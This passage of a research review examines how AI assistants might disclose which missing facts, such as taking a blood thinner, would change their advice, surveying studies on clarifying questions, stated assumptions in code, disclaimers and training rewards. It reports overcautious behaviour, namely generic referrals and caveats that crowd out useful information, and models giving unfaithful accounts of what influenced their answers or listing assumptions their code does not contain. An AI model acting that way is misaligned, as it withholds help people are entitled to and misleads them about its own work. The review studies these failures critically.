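Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, came closer to testing missing context. They withheld part of the input from ten models that can read images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For example, a model might have to name a film's genres from its plot summary, without seeing its poster. The model also had to say what it would answer if it had the poster too, and whether the summary alone was enough to answer. The researchers then supplied the poster. The table gives the median result for each task.

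| Task | Model predicted a change | Answer changed | Changed answers that the model had flagged as unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from the plot or the poster | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Driving questions, from half of a car's cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| Symmetry of a function, from text or an image | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Maximum flow in a network, from text or an image | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |

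In the last two tasks, the text and the image contained the same information, so a model could reasonably predict that its answer wouldn't change. The answers changed anyway, because the models didn't read both versions equally well.

The gap in the film task partly reflects how the researchers posed the question. If an unseen poster could point to any of several genres, repeating the current answer can be the model's best single guess, even when it predicts that its answer will probably change. A disclosure avoids this problem because it is conditional, so the model doesn't have to guess whether the person takes warfarin.

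A fairer test is to ask the models whether the available information settles the question, but they still answered yes too often. When they flagged a film as unsettled, the answer changed 78% of the time, only slightly more often than for films picked at random. Their flags were much more informative for driving, where the median result was that the answer changed in every flagged case, compared with 29% of all cases.

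Javadov and colleagues asked directly about a missing input, so the models didn't have to notice that anything was absent. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose among several short profiles and identify for themselves what a rejected one lacked. When asked which of two films had the director who died later, Llama 3.1 8B rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, and the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

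Across 387 such cases with three models, the named fact alone changed the choice 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence alone did. This is some evidence that the models had named facts that affected their choices. But the effect wasn't clear when Rastogi tried three other models, or when the original three had six profiles to choose from. In an earlier trial, about a third of the specific complaints about missing facts were false, because the profile contained the fact.

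Rastogi's models also had an advantage over an assistant giving advice, because another profile often included the fact that the rejected one lacked, and comparing the two could reveal the gap. Even so, the models named a missing fact in only 21% of cases when nobody asked for one, compared with 73% when Rastogi asked directly. Someone who asks an assistant about ibuprofen gives it no second patient for comparison and probably won't ask what is missing.

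For the last step, an assistant could take a list of possible missing facts, run the re-asking test on a fresh copy of itself, and write the disclosure from the results. This would take more computing time than relying on self-knowledge, but it would measure how each fact changes the advice instead of predicting it. It wouldn't help with facts that aren't on the list.

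## What form of disclosure helps the person asking?

An assistant that knows which missing fact would change its advice can ask about it, state what it has assumed, or give conditional advice that covers more than one answer. Conditional advice usually works best when the person can easily check the fact and it leads to only two or three different recommendations. Asking is better when there are many possible recommendations, or when someone who missed the condition could be seriously harmed. Stating assumptions suits work with many small choices, such as writing code.

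### Comparing the three forms

In the ibuprofen example, learning whether someone takes a blood thinner was worth 2.88. Asking gains all of that value if everyone answers correctly, while a conditional sentence helps only the people who act on it. Let V be the value of the fact, *c* the trouble of answering a question and *r* the share of affected people who act on the sentence.

Gain from asking = V − c

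Gain from conditional advice = r × V

Asking is therefore better when (1 − r) × V is greater than *c*, that is, when the value lost on people who miss the sentence exceeds the trouble of answering. If the trouble of answering is 0.5, the conditional sentence is better than asking only if more than 83% of people on a blood thinner act on it. If just 0.1% of those asking took a blood thinner, the fact would be worth about 0.10. The trouble of answering a question would then exceed its benefit, but the sentence might still be worth including.

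A stated assumption, such as "Assuming you take no blood thinner, ibuprofen is fine", leaves out the alternative. Suppose taking ibuprofen while on warfarin has a utility of −90 and taking nothing has a utility of 0. Someone on warfarin who heeds the assumption takes nothing and gains 90. Conditional advice, which includes the alternative, would bring them to 6, a gain of 96. The assumption provides 94% of the benefit because most of the harm came from taking the wrong drug. It does much worse when the person needs the alternative. A tenant in Scotland who reads "Assuming you live in England, you have 28 days to appeal" learns that this deadline may not apply to them, but not what their own deadline is, which could be next week.

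The choice between a conditional answer and a question depends less on how many values the missing fact could have than on how many different recommendations they lead to. A debt can have any interest rate, yet one threshold may be enough to decide whether to pay it off before investing. Whether a traveller needs a visa depends on which of about 200 passports they hold, and the rules vary so much that "Which passport do you have?" is shorter than any conditional answer. Conditional advice also becomes unwieldy when it depends on several facts. Three yes-or-no facts can produce eight cases, which three questions would settle.

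| Situation | Suitable form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact that the person can check | Conditional advice | "If you take warfarin or apixaban, use paracetamol instead." |
| Many possible recommendations | Question | "Which passport do you have?" |
| Delay would do harm | Advice that is right in every case, then a question | "Hold the burn under cool running water now. How big is it?" |
| The person can't answer yet | Safe advice for now, and where to find the answer | "Use paracetamol until your surgery tells you your kidney result." |
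| Many small choices that are easy to change | Stated assumptions | "I've assumed four guests and metric units." |
| The assistant is about to do something it can't undo | Question | "The bank details on this invoice have changed. Should I still pay it?" |

Conditional advice leaves the person to choose between the options. An assistant that pays an invoice for them has to make that choice itself, and stating its assumption afterwards won't reverse the payment.

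### Stating assumptions in computer code

A model that writes code also has to make choices the request leaves open, because a program must do something definite. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) has the model list these choices next to the code. In one example, a developer asks for a system that checks users' credentials and returns a session token. The resulting code hashes passwords with MD5, which is insecure, and stores sessions only in memory. The developer specified neither choice, and login tests wouldn't reveal the weak password protection.

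After the model writes the code, a second prompt instructs it to list every decision the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. A program links each decision to the relevant lines. The developer can confirm a decision or change it, for example by replacing MD5 with the more secure bcrypt, and the model rewrites only the linked lines.

Wu counts a choice as an assumption if another choice would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently on at least one input. This definition is looser than the test for a decisive fact, because a developer may not care about the difference. Under it, Wu's 180 test programs averaged 3.8 assumptions in about 11 lines of code, so the interface colours each assumption by severity to help developers find the ones that matter.

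Wu scored the lists by comparing them with 676 reference assumptions written by GPT-4o. Wu and another developer checked the 111 reference assumptions for 30 of the programs and kept 109. The score, called F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of listed assumptions that were correct with the share of reference assumptions found. Two open models working together scored 0.816 when they only had to identify the right kind of decision, such as how to handle errors, and 0.66 when they had to name the same decision as the reference.

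Some of the stated assumptions were false. In one case, a model listed an assumption that session tokens expired after an hour, but the code contained no expiry. A developer who trusted that list would think the program was safer than it was. An assistant that misstates its assumptions when giving advice could mislead people in the same way.

In an early trial on 30 tasks, Wu also prompted a model to write the questions it would ask before coding. The questions scored 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the two-step list of assumptions. The comparison isn't fair, because the reference answers were choices in finished code, so a useful question about anything else would have counted as a mistake.

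Changing an assumption was harder than listing it. When Wu changed one assumption in each program by rewriting only the lines linked to it, about 24% of the text changed, but only 83% of the resulting programs compiled, meaning the computer could read them as valid code. Most failures occurred because the change conflicted with another part of the program. When Wu gave the model the whole program and told it to make the change, the model altered 31% of the text, and every program compiled. Similarly, an assistant that learns one of its assumptions was wrong should usually reconsider all of its advice, not only the sentence that mentioned the assumption.

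Wu's evaluation covered the lists and the rewritten code. It didn't measure whether developers who saw the assumptions caught more mistakes, which is the main reason to state them.

### How common are generic warnings?

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models for *Curbside Chatbots*. Each prompt they wrote described one of 19 cases, such as depression or insomnia, in the words of a clinician, a relative or the person affected, and ended with one of five questions. A judge model classified 85% of the answers as recommending seeing a professional. Only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice.

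The 85% figure may be too high. In the sample that people also checked, the judge found this recommendation in 85% of answers, while the people found it in 74%. The people often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Relatives and patients received a recommendation to see a professional in 95% of answers, and clinicians in 66%. That advice is reasonable for most of these cases, which Flathers and colleagues wrote to be serious enough for treatment, but a recommendation that appears in nearly every answer reveals little about the particular case. The disclaimers revealed even less, because their use depended heavily on the model. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%.

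A referral can also take the place of useful information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model included the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, their figure rose to 79%. Many patients would therefore have heard about the drug only if they knew to ask about medication.

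Some of that caution may be justified. The clinician's version of each case named the diagnosis, but the patient's version often described only symptoms. People can lose control of their eating in conditions other than binge-eating disorder, and lisdexamfetamine carries significant risks for people with anorexia, bulimia or bipolar disorder. An answer that named the drug and those three conditions would give the patient something definite to raise with a doctor.

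Models already write conditional advice of this kind for some treatments. Using a keyword search, Flathers and colleagues found that 539 of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for anxiety warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that it wasn't a first choice. Of 408 answers that mentioned deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 382 reserved it for people whom other treatments hadn't helped. Most of these conditions are standard in medical writing, so the results show that models can repeat a well-known condition, which is easier than working out which unstated fact matters for a particular person.

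### Do readers take notice?

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested whether the position of a disclaimer affects how people respond to it. Each of 52 participants read about ten short texts on finance, health or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer. Others had a disclaimer, such as "This is general information, not medical advice," in plain text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted each text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, giving 378 sets of ratings.

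Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.23 out of 5 for plain text, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But they gave an average of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do. The result fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people can report influences that had no effect.

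Todkar argues that disclaimers can make people overconfident, because an AI that admits its limits seems more honest. The evidence is participants' written remarks, including one person's comment that a disclaimer had increased their confidence. The ratings don't establish this, because although trust was high overall, at 3.94 out of 5, the texts contained general, neutral information that may have deserved it. Most participants were also men, and most had a master's degree. A stronger test would give people some advice that is wrong for them and measure how many follow it when they see no warning, a generic warning or a specific condition that would change the advice.

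Financial markets offer better evidence that readers respond to specific warnings. Companies listed in the United States have to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and a long list of general risks can help protect them from lawsuits without telling investors much. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how specific these descriptions were by counting details such as names, places, dates and sums of money, then dividing by the length of the section. When the descriptions were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to the reports and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks.

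This is a correlation, and companies with more important news may have more details to give. Professional investors also have stronger reasons to read a warning closely than someone with a sore back does. Counting details can also reward irrelevant ones, since a sentence about a brand of capsule may contain as many names as one about warfarin.

In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to put risks that could apply to any business at the end of their risk disclosures, under the heading "General Risk Factors". An assistant could likewise put a specific caution, such as one about blood thinners, next to its recommendation and leave any general caution until last.

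### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec has addressed stating assumptions since at least February 2025, when it included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as listed by the blogger Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) says that before an agent acts, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's example of what can go wrong is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

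KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model should cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous request if it can. This is close to conditional advice, although ambiguity and missing context are different problems.

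Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bank details example is one of these, since few people would want an agent to pay without checking. A 3% chance that someone takes a blood thinner is a harder case. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's constitution describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The January 2026 version lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution, but also says Claude should share relevant information by default. Together, these favor including a caveat when it would change what the person does and omitting it otherwise. For long tasks that Claude carries out alone, Anthropic suggests finding a way to ask someone a question while continuing to work, or making choices clear and easy to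 reverse.

### Friction, privacy and responsibility

Questions and caveats can delay the answer a user wants. The assistant can largely avoid this delay by stating in its answer how the advice depends on a missing fact. Users could still start to ignore these conditions if there are too many, so the assistant should name only the most valuable facts. Leaving assumptions unstated can also waste time, since a user who later discovers a wrong one has to start again.

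Questions can pressure people to reveal private facts. Someone who needs advice about a painkiller may not want their pregnancy or HIV treatment in a chat record, but may feel they have to answer to get help. Conditional advice lets them use the fact without typing it. "If you are pregnant, don't take ibuprofen unless a doctor has told you to" works just as well if the assistant never learns whether the person is pregnant.

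When advice requires an answer from the user, the assistant can explain why it is asking, request only the detail it needs, and offer safe general advice to anyone who prefers not to say. Answering "Is your debt's interest rate above 8%?" reveals less than answering "What debts do you have?" A person who answers yes to "Do you take any of these five medicines?" doesn't have to say which one.

Memory features reduce the need to ask but create another privacy problem. KIberblick describes a Model Spec example in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant. If she later asks for help with a message to colleagues, the draft mustn't reveal the pregnancy. A disclosure that draws on something the user said earlier can also expose a secret, so it belongs in the private reply and not in text meant for other people.

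The most serious objection is that a disclosure shifts responsibility to the user. A company could cite the sentence about blood thinners after someone was hurt, even if that person had no realistic chance of understanding it. Whether the shift is fair depends on what the reader has to check. Most people can check a packet for the word "warfarin", but few can judge whether their kidneys are healthy enough for a drug.

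The Model Spec also offers a reason to leave the final choice with the user. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model can raise overlooked consequences but shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have made. That justifies giving people the relevant facts and letting them choose, but not giving a risky recommendation to someone who is unlikely to notice the exception.

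The people most at risk may also be the least likely to act on a warning. An older person with a dozen prescriptions is more likely than most to take a blood thinner, and may find it harder to pick out the right box. If so, averaging *r* across all users would make the conditional sentence look safer than it is.

One remedy is to make the safer option the default. Suppose that ibuprofen has a utility of −190 for someone on a blood thinner, instead of −90, and that half of readers act on any condition that applies to them. Recommending ibuprofen with a warning about blood thinners gives an expected utility of 6.94. Recommending paracetamol, and adding that ibuprofen works better for people who are sure they take no blood thinner, gives 7.94, provided that nobody on a blood thinner switches by mistake. With the original −90, ibuprofen with a warning is better, by 8.44 to 7.94. Both replies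 contain the same facts, but a reader who skips the condition may end up with a dangerous drug combination in the ibuprofen version, and at worst gets slightly weaker pain relief in the paracetamol version.

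## How can models be trained to name the right facts?

Researchers have trained models to ask questions that draw out important facts and, separately, to report which facts influence their answers. An assistant needs both skills to name the missing context that would change its advice. Most of the published experiments use small models and simulated users, so they are better evidence about which rewards work than about how well a leading assistant would do.

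Nearly all of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply with the rest of its group:

Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply to a request earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

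### Rewarding a question for its answer

A clarifying question is useful if the user's reply helps the model reach the right result. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, base a reward on this idea in a method called CIGAsk. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, mainly on questions about company accounts. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward (a past loss that can reduce future tax), but the accounts give figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask which year the user means. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year.

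The reward has three parts. One scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matches the correct answer. Another scores each clarifying question by its information gain:

Gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

These probabilities come from a frozen model, a copy that doesn't change during training. Suppose it gives the correct figure a probability of 20% without the user's reply and 80% with it. The gain is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies each gain by 0.3, so the question adds 0.42 to the reward. A vague question adds almost nothing. In one published conversation, a model without this training asked for more context, the user only repeated the topic, and the model gave the wrong figure.

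The remaining part is a bonus that teaches the model when to ask, using the dataset's labels for ambiguous and clear requests. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request without asking adds nothing.

The table shows how each part affected the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

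| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and bonus | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus did the most to make the model ask questions, and the information gain improved its questions. In conversations where the model asked a question, its answers scored 0.77 with all three parts and 0.70 without the information gain.

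Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates about six in ten of the model's questions would have been about clear requests. After the same training, a Gemma model asked questions in response to about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so the method doesn't always lead to so many unnecessary questions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

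The model's answer score was 0.80 when a frozen model scored its questions, but only 0.61 when the model in training scored its own. Using a much smaller model to simulate the user lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.68. Li and colleagues checked eight of the smaller model's replies and found that only one matched what the user was supposed to want, and mismatched replies make good questions look useless.

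CIGAsk would give no credit for asking whether someone has ibuprofen tablets or capsules, because the answer doesn't affect the result. But it doesn't account for how much harm a wrong result would do. Suppose the frozen model assigns ibuprofen a 97% chance of being the right drug. If the user says they take no blood thinner, the gain is ln(1 / 0.97) = 0.03. If they say they take one, the gain reaches CIGAsk's upper limit of 2. The average is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09, which adds only 0.03 to the reward. The request is clearly worded, so the dataset might label it clear and subtract 0.3 for asking, which would train the model not to mention blood thinners.

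### Weighting facts by their measured effect

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured how much different kinds of information help an AI agent fix software faults. They had GPT-5 mark which of six kinds of information each of 500 real fault reports contained, then rewrite each report three times, leaving out some of that information. An agent given 700 of these shortened reports fixed the fault in 23.7% of cases, compared with 43.8% when it had the full versions.

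The researchers used Shapley values to divide this loss among the six kinds of information. A Shapley value is the average change from adding one item, across all the orders in which the items could be added. Facts that matter only together can therefore still receive a share of the loss. In the earlier example, where each of the two conditions was worth 0 alone and the pair was worth 1.25, each condition has a Shapley value of 0.625.

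Descriptions of the failure, such as error messages, had the largest effect, with a weight of 0.34 out of a total of 1. Implementation details came next at 0.18, and descriptions of what the software should have done had a weight of 0.11. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this ranking is rough.

These weights became part of the reward for CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions for the agent to send before it starts work. A judge model gives each set of questions four scores:

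1. The share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
2. The share that are neither repetitive nor so generic that they would suit any report.
3. The share that the user could answer, judged by whether the full report contains the answer.
4. The average importance of the information that the questions ask for.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set that does badly on one gets no reward and skips the remaining checks. The order of the checks matters because a redundant question is easy to answer and would otherwise raise the third score.

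On 250 new reports, CLARITI helped the agent about as much as GPT-5 did, with fewer questions.

| Source of the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI, imitating examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, without the third score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, without the fourth score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
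| No questions, but the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three faults. The reduction in the number of questions is more convincing, and it fits the change in what the model asked about. CLARITI asked for a description of the failure in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the third score's large effect that questions users can't answer do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That may not be the whole explanation, because without this score the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as often, yet the agent fixed 29.6% of faults with them.

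CLARITI gives each kind of information a fixed weight, so a question about an error message earns the same credit whether or not the message matters to that particular fault. It uses fixed weights because running the agent on every set of questions during training would have taken too long. Giving advice usually takes a single reply, so a developer would have time to measure the effect of each fact in each case.

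### Penalising needless questions

A model rewarded only for spotting gaps may start to report gaps that don't exist. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, guarded against this by mixing incomplete maths problems with an equal number of complete ones. To make an incomplete problem, they deleted a sentence containing a number and checked that the problem was unsolvable without it. A model that reported the gap received the missing sentence and could then continue.

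If spotting a gap and giving a correct answer each have a basic reward of 1, the rewards are:

Incomplete problem = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ if the model reports the gap + 0.7 if its final answer is correct

Complete problem = 1 if the answer is correct − 2 if the model wrongly reports a gap

Here *n* is the number of turns the model takes before it reports the gap. A model that reports the gap immediately and then solves the problem gets a reward of 1, or 0.85 if it made one failed attempt before reporting. On a complete problem, falsely reporting a gap changes the reward from 1 to −1.

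The training had its largest effect on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of gaps it spotted rose from 4.6% to 90.8%, and the share of incomplete problems it solved rose from 1.8% to 61.6%. On a mix of complete and incomplete problems, 96% of those it flagged were incomplete.

The size of the penalty determines how sure the model must be before it reports a gap. If *p* is the chance that a problem is incomplete, reporting a gap can gain at most *p* × 1 and risks losing (1 − *p*) × 2, so it raises the expected score only when *p* is above two-thirds. That may suit maths problems, but an assistant with the same rule would never mention a blood thinner that 3% of users take. For advice, the penalty should reflect the trouble caused to the user and the reward the harm avoided.

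Qiu and colleagues also didn't require the model to say what was missing. It only had to write "insufficient information", and the program supplied the right sentence. The QuestBench results suggest that identifying the missing fact is a separate skill.

### Looking ahead and testing with people

After finding that models rarely ask about vague queries, Zhang and colleagues developed a training method called DialogGRPO. Some questions are valuable mainly because of what they let the model ask next, so DialogGRPO maps out possible conversations before training begins. A stronger model proposes several questions at each point, a simulated user answers them, and a program merges conversations that have uncovered the same details in a different order.

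DialogGRPO gives each question credit for the details it uncovers, up to a limit, and for the average result of the conversations that continue from there. Without the second kind of credit, final answers to the vaguest queries covered less of what users wanted, scoring 0.60 instead of 0.67. In the example with two conditions, the second kind would reward asking about the first condition, even though the answer alone never changes the choice of drug. However, DialogGRPO counts all details equally, so uncovering a preferred format earns as much credit as uncovering a medical condition.

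AskBench, another method from 2026, checks a model's questions against a list of criteria written for each request. Li and colleagues object that writing such a list for every training example would take too much work.

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) avoided that work in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* by starting with detailed descriptions of photographs. They hid up to 15 details from each and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description of the picture. Its reward was the share of hidden details it included.

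With a patient simulated user and one question allowed for each hidden detail, the model recovered 78% of the details after training, up from 28% before. When neither version could ask questions, the trained model recovered 14% and the untrained one 15%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate a picture by describing it to an assistant. The trained assistant produced slightly closer matches. People using it answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in about seven minutes instead of nine. This is the best evidence here that training with simulated users can help real ones. But participants could look at the picture throughout, whereas someone asking for advice may not know the answer to a good question.

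Four of these studies also trained a model only to imitate good examples, and reinforcement learning did better in each.

| Method and measure | Without training | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk, answer score | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| CLARITI, faults fixed | 22.4% (no questions) | 24.2% | 36.8% |
| *Pause or Fabricate?*, problems solved by the smallest Qwen2.5 model | 1.8% | 31.6% | 61.6% |
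| DialogGRPO, coverage of the vaguest queries | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The difference was smallest for DialogGRPO, which used the highest-scoring conversations from its map as examples. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing better examples.

### Teaching a model to report its own priorities

A disclosure also has to predict the model's own advice. To train this, a developer needs to know what influences the model, which is usually hard to establish. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models new priorities and then asking the models about them.

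The researchers invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth, who is looking for a flat, and gave each random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings, for example. To choose between two options, a shopper multiplied each attribute by its weight and took the option with the higher total.

Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, learned from 50 choices by each shopper without seeing the weights that represented the shopper's priorities. The models then made new choices for the shoppers. Weights fitted to these new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the shoppers' original weights, so the models had largely adopted the shoppers' priorities.

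The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. For versions that hadn't learned the shoppers' choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers also tested the models on 100 new shoppers whose choices the models had never seen, so the models had to infer what each shopper would want. The accuracy of their reports on these shoppers rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 after the training.

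That last result is the most relevant to advice, because nobody had deliberately trained the models to have those priorities. It is also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. An outsider could guess that most shoppers prefer a bigger flat, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare the models' reports with such guesses. They also say they can't tell whether the models examine their own workings or have simply learned to give matching reports.

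The models had a list of five attributes to rate, so this training doesn't teach them to think of a missing fact on their own. It also teaches faithfulness rather than correctness.

### Rewarding a mention only when the fact matters

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) add a phrase to a question and see whether the model's answer changes, so they don't need to know the model's priorities in advance. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of that answer would mention the secrecy.

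The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions a phrase that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training phrases had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the phrase would average 0.5.

The researchers used two kinds of phrase, a random word such as "secretly" and an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The table shows the correlation between whether a phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the phrase, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

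| Model and phrase | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The models learned to report the influence of opinions and could sometimes do so on new datasets. They hardly improved at reporting the influence of random words outside the datasets they had trained on. Training on one kind of phrase also did little to improve reporting on the other. Facts about a user's health or debts vary far more than statements of opinion do. A developer would therefore need varied training examples and couldn't assume that success with medicines would carry over to mortgages.

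Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their answer. The models improved at this, but when they had to explain an answer in their own words, they often said the phrase made no difference. A model can evidently learn to recognise an influence without learning to mention it, so a developer should train it directly to disclose influences.

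Another weakness is that the researchers never updated their record, made before training, of which phrases changed the answer. The model's answers may have changed during training, so it could sometimes have been rewarded for explanations that were no longer true.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses simulatability, the measure described earlier, as a reward. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts its answer to a changed version of the question. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction is right, up to ten times. The first model then trains on the successful version and learns to avoid the original. Adding these rewrites made training five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

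In some tests, the change was to remove a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The score combined how often the second model detected that a hint had influenced the answer with how often it correctly ruled this out:

Score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly ruled out)

For gpt-oss-120b, an open model, training raised this score by about 35 points out of 100. In other tests, a language model wrote a related question, such as one asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. Training made predictions about these questions only 2 points more accurate. Adding a fact about the user is closer to this second kind of change, so the 35-point gain probably overstates how much training would help with disclosures.

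The improvement also didn't extend to hints against an answer, because training had used only hints in favour of one. Many decisive facts in advice, such as taking a blood thinner or having an allergy, are reasons against the usual recommendation, so training for disclosures should include plenty of such facts.

### Combining the two kinds of training

A developer could combine these methods to train disclosures directly, as in the design below, which does not come from a published experiment. Pranav and colleagues come closest, since they hide details from complete cases and reward the model for recovering them. But they reward questions rather than disclosures, and they count each detail equally without measuring whether it changes a recommendation.

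1. Collect complete cases, each with everything relevant about a person's situation and advice that an expert or a guideline supports.
2. Hide some of the facts and rewrite the rest as a message that the person might send. Some hidden facts should change the advice, and others should only look as though they might. Include determinable cases, for which the best reply has no disclosure.
3. Find the best advice for each plausible value of each hidden fact. This shows which facts should change the advice.
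4. Run the re-asking test with the same values, using several fresh conversations for each. This shows which facts would change the advice of this particular model.
5. Have the model answer the short message several times, and reward the replies that name the most valuable facts.

The reward in the last step needs a cost for each fact, or the model will learn to list everything:

Reward = total value of the facts named − cost per fact × number of facts named

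A fact should earn its value only if the reply also says which answer matters and what the person should do instead.

The ibuprofen request illustrates this, using the earlier invented utilities and the same 3% of people on a blood thinner. In this example, a further 1% have had a stomach ulcer, and ibuprofen has a utility of −50 for them. If everyone affected acts on the reply, naming the blood thinner is still worth 0.03 × 96 = 2.88, and naming the ulcer is worth 0.01 × (6 + 50) = 0.56. Naming whether someone has already taken paracetamol today, or has capsules instead of tablets, is worth 0. Each fact named carries a penalty of 0.30 because it takes up some of the reader's attention.

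Suppose the model writes five replies that all recommend ibuprofen but name different facts. The last column shows each reply's reward minus the group's average of 1.47.

| What the reply names | Value | Cost | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.47 |
| "Other health conditions", with no details | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.77 |
| Blood thinner | 2.88 | 0.30 | 2.58 | +1.11 |
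| Blood thinner and ulcer | 3.44 | 0.60 | 2.84 | +1.37 |
| Blood thinner, ulcer, paracetamol and capsules | 3.44 | 1.20 | 2.24 | +0.77 |

Training would make the reply with two facts more likely and the silent and generic replies less likely. At first it would also make the list of four more likely, because that reply scores above the average. As more replies name just the two useful facts, the average score would rise toward 2.84 and pass that of the longer list.

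The model should mention a fact only if it is worth more than the penalty per fact. At a penalty of 0.60, the ulcer would no longer be worth including. A developer could set the penalty by measuring how much readers' attention to each warning drops when a reply contains more of them.

### When the advice and the disclosure disagree

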